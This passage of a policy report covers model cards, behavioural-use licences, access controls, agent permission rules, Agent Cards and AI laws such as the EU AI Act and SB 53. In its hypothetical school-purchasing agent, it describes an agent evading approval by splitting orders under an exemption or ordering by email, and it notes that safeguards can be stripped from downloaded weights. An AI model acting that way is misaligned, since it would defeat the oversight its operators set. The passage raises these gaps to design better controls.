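Whisper was still in wide use in September 2026, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, and developers had trained other speech models on its transcripts. OpenAI itself trained large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed. Training on transcripts can pass a fault to the new model, though sometimes in a weaker form. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's output, invents less text on long recordings than Whisper does.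 Developers of such models should therefore measure the fault again instead of copying Whisper's warning or figure.

### A child-safety classifier whose users need the card

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, along with a model card. Technology companies, governments and charities use such classifiers to filter uploads, sort reports and find victims. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that the card will help these organisations use the classifier better. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, is a co-author.

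Their argument rests on the fact that every adopter must choose how suspicious an image has to be before the system flags it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but sends more innocent pictures to human reviewers. OpenAI's card shows how the share of abuse images caught changes with the share of flags that are correct. An adopter can use those figures to set the threshold and decide how many reviewers it needs.

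Most adopters would struggle to get the figures any other way. Possessing the test images is a crime in most countries, so a company can't just run a trial the way Sadeghi and colleagues' participants did with language models. OpenAI tested the classifier through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that controls access to images from past cases.

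The card also breaks down the evaluation by racial group. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other groups. An adopter who knows this can lower the threshold for all images or send more borderline ones to reviewers. Either change would catch more abuse images, but it might not close the gap, and reviewers would have to look at more disturbing material.

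Publishing such a result is risky for OpenAI because rival makers don't publish cards, so a buyer might switch to a competitor whose classifier has the same gap or a worse one. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other classifiers and want every maker to investigate them. They also argue that greater transparency has reduced racial bias elsewhere in image recognition. Public pressure on the makers could produce that effect even if few adopters read the card.

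This is the strongest of the three cases for a card's usefulness, because adopters have to choose a threshold and the figures bear on that choice, whereas CLIP's card mostly rules out the uses product developers have in mind. But Rodriguez and colleagues were writing within weeks of the classifier's release, and they describe what adopters could do, not what any of them had done. To find out whether the card changes anything, researchers would need to know which thresholds adopters chose and whether they used OpenAI's figures to choose them.

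## What can turn a stated limit into a working restriction?

The limits stated in a model card are only advice, and so is Microsoft's warning against running Magentic-UI unsupervised. People who download the files don't promise to follow either. Developers who want a working restriction can forbid a use in the licence, control who gets the model, or build the limit into software.

| Instrument | How it restricts a use | Who can enforce it | Where it fails |
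|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Advises against the use | Nobody, unless a contract refers to the card | Developers can ignore it |
| Behavioural-use licence | Makes the use a breach of the terms | The maker, in court | Courts may not uphold the terms, and copies often lose them |
| Gated download | Gives the files only to people who accept the terms | The maker, before the download | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
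| Hosted service | Keeps the model on the provider's computers | The provider, at any time | The provider sees requests but often can't tell their purpose |
| Refusal training | Makes the model likely to decline | The maker, during training | Some requests get through, and further training can undo it |
| Permission rule | Blocks the action in code | Whoever runs the agent | The agent may have another way to do the same thing |

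### Licences that forbid uses

A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 allows any use as long as people who redistribute the work keep the required notices. A behavioural-use licence also lets people copy and modify the work, but it forbids listed uses and requires anyone who redistributes the work to include the same ban. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that such licences could complement legislation by making developers' views on responsible use legally enforceable.

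The best-known family of licences that restrict use is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses). BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, wrote the first OpenRAIL licence for models. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the restrictions in these licences draw on model cards and datasheets, so a limit that begins as advice on a card can become a prohibition.

A widely used licence, OpenRAIL-M, requires distributors to include its restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs the model. If a university releases a model under a licence with this clause and a ban on surveillance, and a start-up adapts the model and sells it to a police force, the start-up's contract with the police must include the ban. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), which quotes the clause, asks whether the loose wording elsewhere in the licence means that the drafters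 mainly wanted to express ethical concern.

Meta puts its restrictions in a separate acceptable use policy. The Llama 3.1 licence incorporates the policy by reference, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, and the terms also cover models derived from Llama. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), accessing or using the model counts as agreeing to the policy.

Alibaba's policy for Qwen, which the licences don't mention, has a weaker legal basis. Most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence leaves no room for extra restrictions, because it grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms and lists every condition for redistribution.

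*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% of the licensed models had behavioural-use terms, while 61.5% had open-source licences. That 12.1% is roughly 79,000 models, or less than 5% of the total. Behavioural-use terms are more common among popular models. In Chae and colleagues' sample of the 500 most-downloaded models, 17.8% had a custom licence with use restrictions.

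Some makers have since dropped their restrictions. The *Gemma Terms of Use* required distributors to pass on a list of forbidden uses, but Google released *Gemma 4* (2026) under Apache 2.0. Google said in the launch post that it was responding to feedback and wanted to remove "restrictive barriers". DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again. McDuff and colleagues think such changes reflect makers' uncertainty about clauses that are not standardised and that no court has tested.

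### Could a maker win in court?

A copyright licence lets people do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If so, people don't need the maker's permission to copy them.

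The maker could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the start-up left the surveillance ban out of its contract, the university might have a claim against the start-up but probably none against the police. Even that claim could fail, because some American courts won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

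Henderson and Lemley could find no model maker that had sought damages or an injunction over its use restrictions by the end of 2024, though some had suspended accounts. The terms of most open image generators ban sexual images of real people without their consent, but users made such images anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make them, but under California business law rather than a model's licence. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to ban, partly because private terms can deter honest research and competition.

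A maker must also discover the violation. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can scan public code to find projects that load a restricted model, but it is much worse at detecting what people use the model for. The scan would also miss private systems, such as one run by a police force.

Licences can influence even people who don't expect a lawsuit. Hospital lawyers who doubt that a model's maker would sue may still reject the model because its terms ban medical decisions, but only if they see those terms.

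### Do the terms survive copying?

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for projects whose code loads popular Hugging Face models. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Llama's terms, only 0.4% of the links to projects kept a licence of that kind. Overall, the researchers judged that 35.5% of the links between models and projects broke the model's licence.

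The second figure depends on how the licences are interpreted. A project that loads a model by name may contain no copy of it, so an MIT label on the project's code doesn't necessarily relicense the model. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict because they read AI-specific licences as requiring applications to include the original terms. Projects that replaced such a licence with a permissive one account for 84.9% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Two other sets of compatibility rules, designed for conventional software, give rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Under any of these interpretations, someone who installs the project may never learn that some uses of the model are forbidden.

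A newer study by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that AI-specific licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The study covered only models that declare their training data, so this figure isn't evidence of improvement. One of these models was StarCoder, a code-writing model with a behavioural-use licence. Of 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence category.

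Restrictions also disappear when developers adapt one model to make another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 models with the models they came from and found a different licence in 15% of cases. Many of the originals had permissive licences with few restrictions to lose, which helps explain the low figure. The changes mostly replaced Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL terms with less restrictive ones. Gemma's licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms required distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. The derived models' cards were also about half as long as the originals', so later developers may lose the advice as well as the restrictions.

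Carelessness probably explains much of this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the complete licence text with only 4.2% of the models that had a permissive label, compared with 91.9% of applications. Adding a text file takes almost no effort, so developers who omit it are unlikely to be doing so to save work. Jewitt and colleagues estimated in the 2025 study that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A hosting site could help by copying the original licence to each derived model by default and asking developers for a reason if they change it.

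### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers would oppose use restrictions even if they worked. The Open Source Definition, a widely accepted standard for open-source licences, forbids discrimination against people or fields of endeavour. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, concludes that the Llama 3 licences fail on both points and accuses Meta of misusing the term "open source". The rule against discrimination lets developers combine hundreds of open-source components without checking each one for forbidden purposes.

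The Free Software Foundation objects to RAIL licences on ethical grounds too. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*, it argued that the licences limit what users may do without giving them the training data and source code they need to control their own computing. It prefers copyleft licences, which require modified versions to remain free.

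McDuff and colleagues accept that behavioural-use clauses contradict the principles of free software, but reply that the clauses are optional and should be available to makers who worry about misuse. An earlier paper, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), also recommends standard wording, which would reduce the work of checking many different licences.

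The Open Source Initiative is right that licences banning certain uses shouldn't be called open source, since they don't meet the definition. Such bans may still be worthwhile, but the evidence on enforcement is discouraging. They mainly burden careful developers who read the terms, while someone intent on a forbidden use can ignore them at little risk. The case for a ban is strongest when the likely users are companies and public bodies with lawyers.

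### Controlling access

A gated download requires people to identify themselves and accept the terms before they get the files, and some makers approve each request by hand. This strengthens the maker's legal position, because a recorded click is better evidence of agreement than a sentence stating that use counts as consent. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, if users had no real notice of them.

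The gate also lets the maker refuse requests. But reviewing 1,000 requests at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and applicants can misstate their plans. Once someone has the files, the maker can't recall them. If that person uploads a copy elsewhere, others can download it without seeing the gate or agreeing to anything.

A hosted service gives the provider continuing control because the weights stay on its computers. The provider can filter requests and answers, limit how many requests each customer sends, or suspend an account. It can also correct a fault for everyone at once, or end all use of the model by shutting down the service, which Microsoft couldn't do with VibeVoice.

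Even so, a provider can't always recognise an out-of-scope use. The same request to summarise a person's work history could come from that person or from an employer deciding whom to dismiss. Suspension usually comes after some misuse, and it doesn't affect answers that the customer has already saved. Customers also have to trust the provider with their data, which may be unacceptable to a hospital or a law firm. Those customers have good reason to choose a downloadable model, even though its maker has less control over how they use it.

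### Limits built into software

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Because it works inside the model, it doesn't depend on legal enforcement or user accounts, but it makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them. A model that declines 99% of forbidden requests will still answer about 100 out of 10,000. Refusals also depend on detecting a request's purpose, which is as hard for a model as for a provider. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that model makers had no reliable way to stop people from removing safeguards from downloaded weights.

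Agents allow firmer limits because they act through tools, and ordinary code can block a tool call whatever the model outputs. Sandboxes, restricted permissions and required confirmations all work this way. They work best together, because a sandbox alone won't prevent a purchase if the browser inside it has a saved payment card.

Suppose a school wants an agent to reorder supplies, and the model's card includes the exclusion "not for unsupervised purchases". The school first has to decide what supervision means. It might decide that an employee must approve every order, and set up the software as follows:

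1. The agent searches the shops, fills a basket and asks to place the order.
2. Code outside the model holds the request and checks it against the school's rules.
3. The code shows an employee the shop, the items, the total and the delivery address.
4. If the employee approves, the code submits exactly that order with a payment card whose details the model never receives.
5. If the price or anything else changes before payment, the approval lapses and the employee must decide again.

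Fara-7B's stopping points have a similar purpose, but they depend on the model detecting that it has reached one. In the school's system, an order won't go through without approval, even if the model gets the situation completely wrong.

This protection has gaps. If the agent can also send email, it might order by emailing a supplier, so the school has to restrict its use of email too. The employee may approve baskets without reading them, especially if there are dozens a day. To save time, the school might then exempt orders under €20. But the agent could place 15 orders of €19 in one day and spend €285 without approval, so the exemption needs a daily limit.

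### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* proposes a standard file for rules of this kind, which both people and software can read. Each rule names a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation", which here means asking an employee. With the purchasing agent as the subject, the school's rules could be:

| Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
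|---|---|---|---|
| Search and fill a basket | Approved shops | None | Allow |
| Place an order | Approved shops | Total of €200 or less | Require escalation |
| Place an order | Approved shops | Total above €200 | Deny |
| Place an order | Any other shop | None | Deny |
| Change payment details | Any account | None | Deny |

A Policy Card also covers duties, such as notifying the school's finance office after every order. It specifies which events the software must log and how long to keep the records. Exceptions need a named approver, a reason and an expiry date, so a higher limit for the start of term would end automatically. Each card has a version number, so an auditor can compare two versions to find out when a rule changed.

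The rules become a real restriction when code outside the model applies them to every tool call. If the school only gives the file to the model as text, the model will probably follow the rules but might not. *Policy Cards* allows for both arrangements.

The evidence for Policy Cards is still slight. The proposal includes example cards for finance, healthcare and defence, and a validator, which is a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent. The validator would reject a card that expires before it takes effect, or one whose logs could disappear before the next review. This shows that the format can express detailed rules. Finding out whether agents break fewer rules with Policy Cards would require testing the same agents with and without them. A valid card can also contain a bad rule, since the validator would accept a limit of either €200 or €20,000.

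### Agent Cards and signatures

An Agent Card serves a different purpose from a model card, despite the similar name. It is part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard that Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different organisations can work together. An organisation publishes the card as a file at a standard place on its website, where other agents can read it to decide whether the agent it describes suits a task and to find out how to contact that agent.

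*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the 14 fields in version 1.0 of the format. The eight required fields are the agent's name, description, version, skills, technical capabilities, connection details, input formats and output formats. Optional fields cover the provider, login methods, further documentation and signatures.

| | Model card | A2A Agent Card |
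|---|---|---|
| Main reader | A person choosing or studying a model | Software looking for an agent to do a task |
| Main question | What is the model suitable for, and how well does it work? | What does the agent offer, and how can other software reach it? |
| Test results and known biases | Expected | No dedicated field |
| Out-of-scope uses | A section of their own in common templates | No dedicated field |

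A provider could mention limits in the description or link to a fuller document, but the format doesn't require it. For example, a travel-booking agent's card might list "book trains" as a skill but omit that its makers tested it only in France. Software looking for an agent to book a train in Poland would have no structured field to check for this limit. An optional field for excluded uses would help, but the software reading the card would still have to act on it.

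A provider can sign its Agent Card cryptographically, which lets anyone check that the card came from the holder of the signing key and hasn't been altered since. The signature doesn't show that the agent can do what the card claims. If the travel company signs a card that wrongly promises bookings across Europe, the signature will still be valid. Checking the claim requires a test of the agent or a report from someone who has tested it.

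Public Agent Cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310. Organisations can also share cards through private registries or set up connections directly, so this count doesn't measure how many agents use the protocol.

### System cards that software can read

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want system cards to be machine-readable too, so that companies can use them in automated risk checks. They propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that keeps a running record of security and safety problems. Software companies already give publicly known security flaws standard identifiers, called CVE numbers, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The proposal adds similar identifiers for safety hazards, such as a model's tendency to produce a particular kind of harmful output.

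If Whisper's tendency to invent text had an identifier, each company with a product based on Whisper could record whether it had tested for the fault and fixed it. A hospital's software could search for that identifier across all the products the hospital uses and block any product with no recorded fix until someone had reviewed it. The hospital would no longer need an employee to find the warning on the original model's page, but it would still depend on each company reporting honestly and on someone having discovered the fault and given it an identifier.

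## What do laws and government buyers require?

In the European Union, a company's description of an AI system's purpose can determine which legal duties apply. California requires developers of the largest models to publish intended uses and restrictions, and American federal agencies must request similar information when they buy language models.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. One AI assistant could both summarise a novel and rank job applicants, so its classification depends largely on its "intended purpose".

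The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the purpose follows from the instructions, the technical documentation, and any sales material or statements. Both model cards and advertisements can therefore count as evidence of it. This is a problem for makers whose documents disagree, as Microsoft's did about commercial use of Fara-7B.

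"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means a use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It does not require bad intentions. A teacher who grades essays with a spelling assistant would be misusing it in this sense. An agent that called the assistant to grade essays would be too, if the assistant's provider could have foreseen this.

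### What instructions for use must contain

The EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for deployers, the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents, which overlap with those of a model card but cover more.

| Required in the instructions | Closest part of the 2018 model card |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended use |
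| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | Metrics, factors and quantitative analyses |
| Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Out-of-scope use and ethical considerations |
| Performance for particular people or groups, "when appropriate" | Disaggregated evaluation |
| Input requirements and relevant facts about the data, "when appropriate" | Training data and evaluation data |
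| Measures for human oversight | None |
| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None |

Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions. A limit stated on a model card is only advice, but a hospital that ignores the same limit in a high-risk system's instructions could be breaking the law.

The words "when appropriate" give providers some discretion over results for separate groups. Providers have also had a legal reason not to test groups separately, because European privacy law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and health. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and partly removes this obstacle. It doesn't require anyone to run these tests, but it lets providers and deployers of any AI system or model use such data to find and correct serious biases. They may do so only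 if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
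| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore doesn't yet require the seller of a hiring tool to supply these instructions, though discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

### What model makers must tell downstream developers

General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules because they can be built into many different systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, their providers must give downstream developers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties.

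Annex XII to the Act lists the minimum information developers must receive, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy and its licence. The list also covers technical details, such as the maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data.

Regulators can request a fuller file that includes test results and the methods used to detect biases in the data. The minimum list for downstream developers includes neither. But the general duty covers limitations as well as capabilities, so a developer could still argue that understanding a model's limits requires test results.

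The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and voluntary, turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form. Each entry indicates who should receive it: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. In the entry on intended uses, a provider describes either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits. It can therefore complete the entry without separating uses it has ruled out from uses it never tested.

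The form also has an entry for a link to the acceptable use policy, or a statement that none exists. This would make policies such as Alibaba's for Qwen easier to find. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter also agree to answer downstream developers' requests for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. But they don't have to publish their completed forms, so most people can't use them to compare models.

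Signing the code helps a provider show that it complies, but doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, notes that only an official European standard could create one. The Commission hadn't yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence allows people to use, change and share the model, and if the makers publish the weights and information on the architecture and how to use the model. A repository with weights but no card would probably fail the information requirement. Makers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

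The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also exclude models released under research-only or non-commercial licences, but allow narrow restrictions aimed at serious safety risks. A maker that bans a long list of uses could therefore have to produce more documentation than one that allows any use.

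### Does an exclusion settle who is responsible?

Excluding high-risk uses can keep the maker's own product out of the high-risk category, but if another company turns the product into a hiring tool, somebody still has to meet the high-risk duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. So does a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original maker then stops being the provider of that particular system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) similarly argues that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and may take on the provider's duties by doing so.

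A user could do this without realising. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. That could change the system's purpose for the employer, and a lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb".

An exclusion must also match everything else the maker publishes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover systems whose makers present them as suitable for almost anything. If the makers don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The exclusion must be clear and concrete, and a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

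This could affect Foundry Agent Service, for example, if regulators treat it as an AI system. Microsoft warns against uses that could affect people's jobs, but it also describes the service as "use-case agnostic". A regulator would have to decide whether the warning or the broader description better represents the product.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI appear to still be a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The guidelines were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July.

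An exclusion can also free the original maker from its usual duty to help a system's new provider. Under the Omnibus, that help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The maker owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

| What the original maker supplied | Who has the provider's duties for hiring | What help the original maker owes under this rule |
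|---|---|---|
| An assistant whose documents consistently exclude high-risk uses | The company that turns it into a hiring tool | None |
| A customer-service assistant whose documents don't mention high-risk uses | The company that turns it into a hiring tool | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |
| An assistant that the terms exclude from hiring but the advertising shows ranking applicants | The original maker, under the draft guidelines, unless another company rebrands or substantially modifies it | The same help, if another company becomes the provider |

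*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, warns that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. A new tool or a different prompt can change an agent's purpose without any change to the model.

### A hiring tool built on an agent framework

Suppose a company called Larkfield builds a hiring tool with Relay, the fictional open-source framework described earlier, and a general-purpose model called Heron. Relay's documents advise against using it for employment decisions. Larkfield's tool reads job applications, scores each applicant and sends the 20 with the highest scores to a recruiter. Larkfield sells the tool to employers in the EU under its own name.

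The tool is high-risk because the Act lists software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, so the tool stays there even though the recruiter makes the final choice. Regulators would also assess linked agents as a whole, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent extract qualifications and another rank the applicants. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never listed systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their personal data counts as profiling.

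Larkfield is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name, so the rule on changing a system's purpose isn't needed here. Larkfield would have the same duties without Relay's warning.

Relay is probably a component rather than an AI system, because it can't infer anything until someone connects a model. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system normally have to agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. The Act exempts free, open-source tools from this requirement, so Larkfield has no right to help from Relay's makers. Larkfield will have to test for itself whether, for example, listing some applicants first, as Relay does, affects their scores.

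Heron's maker has more obligations to Larkfield. It must give Larkfield the documentation for downstream developers unless the open-source exemption applies. The requirement for a written agreement covers general-purpose models even if they are open-source, but the Act doesn't explain how a maker should reach an agreement with everyone who downloads a model.

Larkfield might also train Heron further on old job applications. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this would make Larkfield the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the training significantly changed Heron's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and training on a small set of job applications would use far less.

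Larkfield then has to write the instructions for use. Suppose its tests show that the tool selects 90% of qualified applicants under 50, but 78% of those aged 50 or over. If one in six qualified applicants is in the older group, the average is 88%:

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 78\% = 88\%$$

An employer who saw only the average wouldn't know that the tool misses qualified older applicants more than twice as often as younger ones (22% compared with 10%). Leaving out the separate figures seems inappropriate for a hiring tool. Larkfield should also state which languages and kinds of job it tested, and how recruiters should look for good applicants the tool rejected.

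The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027, but Larkfield may be able to postpone them further. A system lawfully on the market before the Act's cut-off date has a grace period, which lasts until its maker significantly changes the design. Selling new copies doesn't end the grace period, but replacing Heron with a newer model might. A different model could rank the same applicants quite differently, so Larkfield would be unwise to assume the change is minor.

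### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. SB 53 doesn't cover agent frameworks as such, and very few of the models on Hugging Face used enough training compute to qualify.

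When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The report has to include:

- the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the model's intended uses
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use
- a way for people to contact the developer

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk here covers events such as the death of more than 50 people, so the summaries don't have to include ordinary errors or biases.

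A developer can put all of this in a model card or system card, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. SB 53 doesn't specify how precise the entries on use must be. "General assistance with text and code" would arguably satisfy the requirement on intended uses, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to use the model for medical notes.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but only from the larger developers. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order can't override SB 53 without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

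### What federal agencies ask vendors for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the American government, issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. It implements an executive order that sets two principles for the language models agencies buy. The models should be truthful, and their developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements that the user didn't ask for. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

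For an ordinary purchase, OMB tells agencies to obtain four things:

1. an acceptable use policy that explains appropriate and inappropriate uses
2. a model card, system card or data card, with information on training, risks and test scores
3. guidance for the people who will use the product
4. a way for those people to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more where they need it, including tests for political bias, details of system prompts and filters, and changes made by other companies. Those details are particularly useful for agents, because a reseller might put someone else's model behind its own prompt, and the original model card wouldn't describe the resulting system. Where possible, agencies should avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data.

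The memo makes model cards part of the normal paperwork for federal purchases, which gives vendors seeking contracts a strong reason to supply them. But it covers a narrower range of bias than most model cards do. A vendor could test whether a model favours one party's policies without checking whether it makes more mistakes with women's CVs than with men's.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that would let agencies use AI products for any lawful government purpose. Under the clause, a vendor could still warn an agency that its model performs badly at a task, but would have much less power to forbid the task.

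### The argument over compulsory documents

Supporters of compulsory documentation can point out that voluntary disclosure puts honest makers at a disadvantage. OpenAI took that risk with the card for its child-safety classifier. If every maker had to report the same kinds of results, OpenAI would no longer be the only one disadvantaged by reporting them.

When the law requires a statement, someone also has the power to act if it is false or missing. Under the AI Act, providers judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, but national authorities can check. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says this combines flexibility with accountability, because providers must be able to justify their decisions later.

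Fair comparison needs common tests as well as common headings. Two hiring tools could both report 90% accuracy, one on invented CVs and the other on real applications. European standards could eventually set common test methods, but the European Parliament timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

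Cost is the most common objection. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that late standards and missing national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. IAPP reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. If documenting one product takes 500 hours, that is about 1% of a year's work for a company of 30 people, but only 0.01% for one of 3,000.

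Critics also worry that companies will fill in the required fields without disclosing much. California's broad wording on intended uses makes this easy. More detailed rules would help, but would also raise costs and could become outdated. The EU tried to balance these concerns in its public database of AI systems. Providers who decide that a system isn't high-risk despite its listed use must still register it, but the Omnibus shortened the form.

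Defensive wording is harder to fix because makers can benefit from it under the AI Act. A maker that clearly excludes high-risk uses doesn't have to tell a new provider about known failures. This adds to a concern already raised about voluntary cards, that exclusions mainly protect their makers. The draft guidelines call for consistency, which makes it harder for a maker to exclude a use in its terms while advertising it, but a consistent exclusion can still leave the next developer without this information.

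One solution would be to let makers exclude high-risk uses but require them to disclose serious failures they already know about. They wouldn't have to run new tests or support a use they object to, and they could keep their trade secrets. For example, if the maker of an office assistant knew that it often misread employment dates, a company turning it into a hiring tool would learn of the fault before the tool rejected any applicants.
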